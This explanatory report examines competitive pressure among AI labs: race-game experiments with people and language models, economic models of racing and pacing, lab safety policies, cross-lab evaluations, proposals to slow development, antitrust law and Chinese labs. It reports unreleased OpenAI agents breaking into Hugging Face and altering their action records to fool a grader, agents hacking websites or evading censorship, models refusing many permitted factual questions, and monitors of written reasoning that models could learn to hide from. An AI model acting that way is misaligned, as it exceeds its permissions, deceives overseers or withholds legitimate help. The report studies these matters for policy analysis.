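In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round, which multiplied the odds by about 2.4.

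Players who were behind also chose unsafe moves more often. The paper takes its title from this finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that people copy a rival's risks. When both players had just made safe moves, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis excluded players' opening moves. When a player had just made an unsafe move and the rival a safe one, being behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of another unsafe move.

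The game can't show whether competition makes real labs less careful, because every participant had a rival. Measuring that effect would require a comparison group that played alone or without a prize for finishing first. A setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment also leaves out the third step of the race argument, the harm to others. Players knew the exact risk, which no lab does, and were individuals playing for a few pounds, whereas a lab has employees who may object and a reputation to protect. Some of these differences would make labs more careful than the players and others less, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

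Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe move at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is closer to the table above than human play was.

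In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent), while GPT-5.4-nano made them about equally often in every position. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than position. Telling a model that it represented a bold executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points.

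The models also may not have understood the game. When the researchers tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The study is useful to anyone who wants to simulate an AI race with language models, but it is very weak evidence about how companies behave.

### How much of the push comes from the contest?

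Labs might hurry even without a rival to beat, because they want revenue sooner. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate this motive from other reasons to hurry. Gan models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months when they follow a common rule that maximises their joint value.

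Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. For the racing labs, the answer is a cut of 8.3 percent a month, measured as cumulative hazard, and it has three parts:

- **Discounting, 0.25:** a lab prefers to have its money sooner.
- **Shared hazard, 0.50:** each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75.
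- **The contest, 7.5:** a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the market.

The hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, which Gan sets at one half. κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets it at 0.075, which means that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Under the common rule the hurdle is only 0.25, because some lab will win the prize regardless of the pace.

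The contest's large share follows mostly from how Gan set up the calculation. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set κ so that this was their best choice. The 7.5 is what discounting and shared hazard do not explain. If real labs race partly out of pride or a sense of mission, the contest's share also includes the effect of those motives.

In a second comparison, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when the labs race and 6 percent under the common rule. Removing the contest alone lowers it to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap. If the labs have already been made to count the whole danger, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for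 65 percent of the gap.

The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and shared hazard becomes the larger cause. If the starting figure is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest can explain the speed he assumes. In surveys, AI researchers typically estimate 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the figure should be higher for a full-speed race than for AI development in general.

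The model is also more about speed than about safety work, because every lab in it devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety whatever its rivals do. Racing therefore reduces the time available for safety research but not the effort per month. When Gan raises the safety share to 25 percent for every lab, the labs race faster in response, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

If Gan's labs all published every finding at once, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with the earlier result that information makes a race more dangerous, because Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are, while Gan's labs receive the discoveries themselves. Chinese labs come closer to publishing everything at once than American labs do, but they still withhold some findings, and a lab with a few months' head start still has a reason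 to hurry.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two American labs have safety policies that take their competitors into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers the most dangerous abilities of its models, has had such a clause since April 2025. It says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

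Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says "we cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry-wide measures, but it promises to act in line with them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

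One such measure concerns models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models have security strong enough to resist even well-resourced attackers, but it promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as they are now and will cover more kinds of use.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to keeping risk at acceptable levels regardless of what other labs did. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the commitment to pause development but weakened none of the existing safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it can still choose to pause.

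OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safety requirements if a rival is careless, while Anthropic's commits it to do more if its rivals are careful. Anthropic's promise resembles the strategy of copying a rival's safe moves in the experiment. It could help keep standards high once most labs had adopted them, but it doesn't encourage any lab to adopt them first.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful lab paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. In Gan's model, by contrast, one lab that slows to the common pace alone lowers the risk from 75 to 57 percent, because its rivals slow down a little too. That is only about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. However, the labs in Gan's model are all equally careful, so it can't show whether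 careless labs would take the lead, as Anthropic fears.

These clauses are good evidence that both companies take the race argument seriously, but they don't show that either has done less safety work because of it. A company that wants more freedom also has an interest in blaming its rivals.

### Testing time and unruly agents

There is little public evidence on how long labs spend testing. The Decoder wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that some testers who once had months to examine a model now had only days.

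The race argument predicts that OpenAI's safety reviews would get shorter, since it had far more serious competitors in 2025 than when it tested GPT-4. But shorter reviews aren't necessarily weaker, because OpenAI now relies on automated tests, backed by in-depth reviews, and computers can run many tests in a day. Shorter reviews would be most likely to miss dangers that take a person weeks to find. A better test of the race argument would compare reviews that a lab finished just after a rival's launch with reviews it finished in quieter months, but no lab publishes the dates needed to do this.

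The writers who visited Chinese labs in May 2026 heard about commercial pressure there too. Colville wrote in Lingua Sinica that competition was pushing companies to release agents as fast as possible, while their technicians struggled to control them. One developer said the main difficulty was stopping the company's agent from hacking websites. When Colville used an agent that Tencent had built into WeChat, it tried to get around China's internet censorship to find information. He blames the rush to release, but agents also misbehave when developers are careful.

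The same developer's team had written its own safety rules for agents, drawing partly on the work of METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Technicians had been working on the problem for months before China's internet regulator issued its opinions on agents. Competition evidently did not stop them from doing safety work their product needed.

Technicians at Moonshot, a Chinese lab, called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence, because they had too little computing power to build it. A shortage of chips explains their lack of interest at least as well as competition does. Nobody has compared the safety spending of Chinese and American labs.

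### Do labs also compete on safety?

Businesses don't want a model that invents facts or deletes their files, so a lab can win customers by being more reliable than its rivals. Tencent's work on making Hy4 invent fewer facts is an example. Competition can also spread good safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic has committed to matching competitors' safety measures if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost.

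A lab may also fear getting caught. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which careless developers are sometimes found out, and then nobody adopts their product. In the two-player experiment, an unsafe move against a safe rival earns 2.4 points in a round and a safe one earns 1. If exposure were added and reduced the 2.4 to zero, the safe move would earn more on average in that round only if the chance of exposure were above 58 percent. The prize for finishing first would raise that threshold.

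Customers notice quickly when a coding agent breaks their software. They are much less likely to notice that a lab's security is too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model, and most of the harm from such a theft would fall on other people. If labs compete on safety mainly to please customers, they will probably do well on reliability and neglect protections that benefit other people.

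Anthropic's policy partly fits this prediction. Its conditional promises include expensive security that customers would hardly notice. But it also promises to maintain its safeguards against helping amateurs make biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Those safeguards mostly protect people who aren't its customers, and they can annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. Anthropic might have made this promise out of conviction, or because it fears scandal or regulation.

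## Can rival labs agree on safety and on the pace of development?

American labs cooperate on some safety work, but they have not agreed on a pace of development. They have tested each other's models, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Several chief executives now say the industry should slow down. Two labs have held back training, though each made that decision alone and can reverse it.

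### What rivals did together before 2026

Rivals find it easiest to agree on how their products connect. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools and data. Connecting 10 AI applications to 200 tools could take 2,000 connectors, one for each pair. With the protocol it takes 210 implementations, one for each application and each tool. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google announced its support in April. The protocol changed how the labs built their products, but it didn't require any lab to reveal secrets or slow development.

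In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several outside institutes published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, about the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. On hard problems the model needs this text as working memory, so anyone who reads it may catch a plan to cheat. The researchers warned that labs could easily lose this way of monitoring models. Training the reasoning to look presentable could teach a model to hide things, and a lab might switch to an architecture that reasons in numbers instead of words. They asked developers to measure how readable the reasoning is and to consider the result when they train and release models. Following that advice would rule out some architectures, but it isn't binding, and it is hard to point to a design that a lab dropped because of it.

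OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer and ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models. Each company relaxed some of its own safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published the results in August.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting tricks meant to get forbidden answers. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more things up. Anthropic tested the models in long simulated conversations and found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to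 help with misuse. Every model except o3 was sometimes too eager to agree with the user.

Each lab published findings favorable to the other, which makes the results more believable than a lab's report on itself. The results can't be used as a ranking, because the two sets of tests differed and each lab knew its own models better. The exercise didn't delay any releases, since all the models were already on sale and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the results came out. The labs also remained rivals. Wired reported in early August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over a breach of its terms, but would still allow access for safety tests.

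*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other ways labs could cooperate, such as reporting accidents to one another, pooling computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Of these, only the pause would directly require a lab to hold back a product.

### The call to slow down

An open letter in 2023 called on every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, as Felstead recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). In a July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) by the economists Fudenberg and Koh.

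An accident at OpenAI the same month made the request more urgent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills when its agents began communicating through a shared software repository. They broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find some of the answers, and then, to fool the automated grader, altered the records of their actions.

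Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this accident as one of two reasons to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
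2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with support from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Within hours, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had endorsed versions of the plan (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", but he made no promise in the posts quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk also had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres (IBTimes Australia, *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*).

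On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

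The evaluators are the most concrete result of the September essay. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models close to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The evaluators only check and report, so a lab that disagrees with them can proceed anyway.

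In September OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and it says this hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work.

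Neither delay came from an agreement. OpenAI wrote that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, and press reports linked its pause to its own accidents. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, and presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. In December, the two companies issued a joint statement about weaknesses their models had found in widely used cryptography, but it set no limit on training.

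### Two proposals on one day

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers. Regulators could block a dangerous training run or release. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except in safety work. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds, which a lab could cross only if its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei didn't propose values for the thresholds.

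Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts 14 days, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants for everyone. He may regard it as a trial. A short wait is also what one would expect from a company that thinks a long one is worthwhile only if its rivals wait too.

A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and society could raise the limits as safety methods improved. They argued that even a model with the right goals could slip out of control if people no longer understood what it was doing. They left open who would enforce the limits.

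OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it follows directly from the training loss L:

perplexity = e^L

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probability is one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Stronger models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

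Labs can't easily compare their figures, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while another splits it into 50 tokens and has a perplexity of 16. Both models give the whole passage the same probability, since 4¹⁰⁰ equals 16⁵⁰, even though the second model's perplexity is four times as high. Measuring the loss per character would solve this, but the labs would still have to use the same text. OpenAI's published figures were measured on its own internal code, which outsiders can't see.

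OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan went further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last point matters most for research direction, because a lab that had reached the limit in pretraining could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, and perplexity wouldn't measure the gains. The cap would then change how labs made progress without necessarily slowing them down.

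A lab could also game the cap by making its model look weaker than it is, for instance by keeping the kind of text used in the test out of its training data. Ordinary benchmarks have the opposite problem, since labs want high scores on them. Combining perplexity with tests of what a model can do, as OpenAI suggests, would make gaming in either direction harder.

### When would two firms pace themselves?

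Labs could also slow down without a law if each expected the others to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows when that could work. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Only if at least one firm's capability is above the threshold do both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold.

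Until a disaster happens, the first firm earns

profit = e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

where A₁ is its own capability and A₂ its rival's. α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. α is the larger of the two, so both firms gain when both advance.

Pacing means moving along the safety threshold at speed g. A firm that paces instead of racing gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. If its rival slows down as well, the firm saves (1 − g)β, because it no longer loses business to a racing rival. The net cost of slowing down together is therefore only (1 − g)(α − β). The outcome depends on how these two costs compare with λ, the effective hazard of racing:

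- **λ below (1 − g)(α − β):** only racing lasts. The danger is too small to justify slowing down even together, so either firm would gain by breaking a pact.
- **λ between the two costs:** racing and pacing are both possible. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- **λ above (1 − g)α:** racing breaks down and pacing survives. A firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

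The table shows what each firm earns over time, as a multiple of its starting rate of profit, if α = 2, β = 1, g = ½, the discount rate is 3, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard λ | Both race | Both pace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

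An agreement helps most in the middle row. Pacing together is worth 16 percent more than racing together, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. If each firm can convince the other that it will slow down, neither has a reason to break the agreement. A voluntary pact would collapse in the first row, and the firms would hardly need one in the last.

Suppose racing instead of pacing adds 20 percentage points a year to the growth of a lab's profit, and a rival's racing subtracts 10. In the model, the labs would then pace together only if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10 percent a year, and a lab would slow down alone only if the risk exceeded about 20 percent. If racing adds more than 20 points, which seems likely in a market growing this fast, the labs would tolerate an even higher risk. The model's firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg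 and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would be easier to restrain.

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, because a pacing firm then hardly has to slow down. Raising the speed of safety research, g, from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2. But if safety has fallen too far behind, a firm in the lead races on forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

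### Why hidden models make a pact harder

Labs keep their best models in-house for months, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay L. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival then races too, but it never catches up.

With the numbers from the table and a hazard of 0.9, secretly racing is worth 0.395 if the delay is half a unit of time, slightly less than the 0.400 from pacing. If the delay is a full unit, it is worth 0.410, so the firm cheats. The firm keeps pacing only if the delay is at most about 0.61, or 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6. Pacts are most sensitive to secrecy when the hazard is only just large enough to justify them. If the hazard is high enough, the firm keeps pacing however long the delay.

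In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness about capabilities made the race more dangerous, but the teams choose a safety level once and can't react to what a rival does afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can answer a rival's sprint with one of their own, and that threat discourages cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is closer to how labs behave, since labs release new models every few months.

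Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay before a rival discovers a lab's secret progress. But the rival has to find out, so an evaluator who sees a lab racing ahead does little to deter it if they must leave this out of their public report or publish months later. The terms on redactions and publication delays may therefore matter as much as the evaluators' access to the lab.

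The theoretical model also assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing an unreleased system. An unreleased system can also help a lab build the next one. Secrecy is probably more dangerous in practice than in the theoretical model, because the public can be exposed to a risk before rivals or regulators know the system exists.

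### Would a deal be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a court could well see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

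Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause similar models until someone finds a way to reduce the danger.

- **Voluntary pauses:** each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because the labs have no agreement.
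- **A shared auditor:** each lab signs its own contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's product.
- **A formal pact:** the labs promise one another to pause. This carries the greatest risk of per se condemnation.

The features that would make a pact work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. A safety defence might fail too. In the 1970s a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pact meant to prevent catastrophic risks to people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to consider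 the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from states that don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

In September Amodei asked the US government to consider waivers that would let American labs coordinate without breaking antitrust law, as Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported. OpenAI thinks the labs don't need an exemption. That view is easy to defend for common tests, accident reports and evaluators that each lab admits on its own terms. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published nine days after Amodei's essay, concentrated on this kind of cooperation, including common measurements and incident reporting.

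The cap that OpenAI proposed in November is harder to defend. If competitors agreed not to sell models above a certain capability, they would be limiting what customers could buy. A pact would be easier to sustain if they told each other how far their unreleased models had progressed, but that could also count as sharing competitively sensitive information.

The White House's support for the accord wouldn't necessarily protect the labs. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' knowledge of a joint scheme to hold up gasoline prices did not excuse the oil companies involved, because Congress hadn't authorised the scheme. Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty with new guidance that puts good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as an earlier Lawfare article proposed. But the guidance would not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

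A law that required every frontier lab to stop at the same thresholds would remove most of the legal risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's November proposal is therefore legally safer than the waiver he asked for in September, but slower, because Congress would have to pass it.

### A cartel of incumbents?

Some critics think the labs want the exemption for other reasons. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel that benefits Anthropic, and that heavy regulation would crush new companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. It especially objects to doing so under a plan from the company that is winning the race and preparing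 to sell shares.

Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, according to Fortune (2026). His example, in a copy of the post at The Code, is SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below $500 million. He also wants his proposed federal law to cover only frontier developers. In his November essay he conceded that self-regulation isn't enough, which partly answers Karpf.

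The exemptions protect startups but do less for a company that has grown enough to challenge the leaders. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, or 40 percent of the revenue of a company at SB 53's threshold. A smaller developer would need a smaller contract, but the cost of compliance would still take a larger share of its revenue.

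A limit on capability could erode the leader's advantage, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits at the safety threshold while the follower races to catch up. An incumbent that wanted to protect its lead would do better with rules that are expensive to follow than with a cap that everyone can reach. The labs' motive can't be inferred from profits alone, because both firms in the model pace for profit. A better test is whether the labs still compete on price and quality below the cap, and whether somebody other than the labs sets it.

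Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This is a reason to have several evaluators with different funders, but it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong.

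Others think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei replies that a ban is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

### What if Chinese labs don't join?

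None of the accord's signatories is Chinese. If American labs halved their pace while Chinese labs kept theirs, a lead of three to seven months would disappear in six to fourteen months. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but gaining even one year at half speed would take two. American labs would lose their lead well before then.

This calculation probably exaggerates how fast Chinese labs would catch up. They have far less computing power, and they learn partly from American models, so their progress might slow if those models improved more slowly. Amodei wants to widen the gap further with export controls, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. American labs could then use part of their larger lead to work on safety.

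The same measures may make China less willing to cooperate. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which called the September essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. He also reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, neither government needs to trust the other's motives, but each must be able to see quickly when the other speeds up. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline would let each government warn the other about an accident, but not check what the other country's labs are training.

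## Who decides what Chinese labs build?

Chinese labs seem to choose their own architectures. Beijing decides much of what their chatbots may tell the Chinese public, and since 2025 it has increasingly influenced which chips they buy, where their senior staff travel and what technology they send abroad. The content rules and proposed export controls are public, but most of what is known about the pressure over chips and travel comes from anonymous sources.

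### Two accounts of Beijing's part

People who think Beijing directs the labs can cite many ways the state influences them. A 2017 government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Labs need official clearance to launch a chatbot in China, the state now owns part of DeepSeek, and officials decide whether some researchers may go abroad. Shao suggested to Lambert that DeepSeek was becoming the next Huawei, "willingly or not". If so, Beijing hardly needs to give written orders, because a founder who depends on officials for permits and chips will learn what those officials want.

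The other account is that the labs decide for themselves what to build, within a fragmented system. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that there was no master plan and that no level of government had a clear playbook. He told Shao that if Beijing were nationalising a lab, it would be as obvious as in the United States. Shao thinks district officials mostly want to report that they have funded something related to AI.

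Local officials' incentives support this second account. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what its contributors heard around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. According to Graylin, superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Officials assessed this way have good reason to want a lab's headquarters in their district, but very little reason to care how its models' attention layers work.

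Lambert heard no hint that the top levels of government influence technical decisions about models. Many people did mention government interest or help, but not in enough detail for him to report. His group visited most of the leading labs but couldn't get into DeepSeek, where state influence would be most interesting to look for. He talked to the people at Alibaba who decide whether to release a model openly, but he guessed that senior leaders he hadn't met made those decisions at the other labs.

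His visit is only weak evidence about whether top officials influence technical decisions. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they do, and that a visitor would have a 20 percent chance of hearing about it if so. After a visit with no hints, the probability of influence falls only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44 percent.

The anonymous reader who claimed to work at a Chinese lab also complained in the comments on Interconnects that broader perspectives are often overwhelmed by an engineering mindset "and also by power". "Power" could equally mean officials or the company's own bosses.

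### No known order on architecture

No publicly known order from Beijing tells a lab which attention method, how many experts or which optimizer to use. Secret instructions are possible, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax now use three different attention designs, which is evidence that they aren't all following the same one.

Probably the best evidence that Beijing leaves architecture to the labs is that they still each pay for their own pretraining, even though China is short of chips. If the government wanted to direct architecture, an obvious first step would be to pick one design and make the labs share it. Lambert told Shao that if Chinese labs treated DeepSeek's architecture as a standard and DeepSeek shared its training code, the computing power saved would be a huge win for China's economy. He thought the industry was too decentralised and competitive for that to happen.

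Chinese labs also seem to choose their own research direction, though the evidence for this is thinner than for architecture. Beijing's plans encourage companies to put AI to use across the economy, but the labs moved from larger models to reinforcement learning and then agents, as American labs did. They didn't need to be told to do this, because they could see which American products were selling. On present evidence, Beijing has no direct role in architecture and offers general encouragement on research direction. Its other policies can still affect both, mainly by influencing which chips the labs can use.

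### What the content tests require

Beijing is far more specific about what a model may say. Measures in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. The measures don't cover models that a company uses only for research or offers only abroad.

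A technical standard first issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks that a company has to check for, which range from inciting people to overthrow the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Before training, the company has to sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. It also has to inspect at least 4,000 items from the whole collection by hand, and at least 98 percent of them must be acceptable. During training, it must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of their quality.

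The company then tests the finished model on questions drawn from banks it has written itself:

| Kind of question | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | at most 5% refused |

A lab can't pass by making its model refuse everything about China, because the test also includes questions about the country's political system, history and heroes that the model should answer. On a test with 300 forbidden and 300 permitted questions, the model has to refuse at least 285 of the forbidden ones and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. Because the forbidden questions are only a sample, a model that refuses 93 percent of all such questions would still pass that part about one time in ten, and a lab that wants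 a 95 percent chance of passing it needs a true refusal rate of nearly 97 percent.

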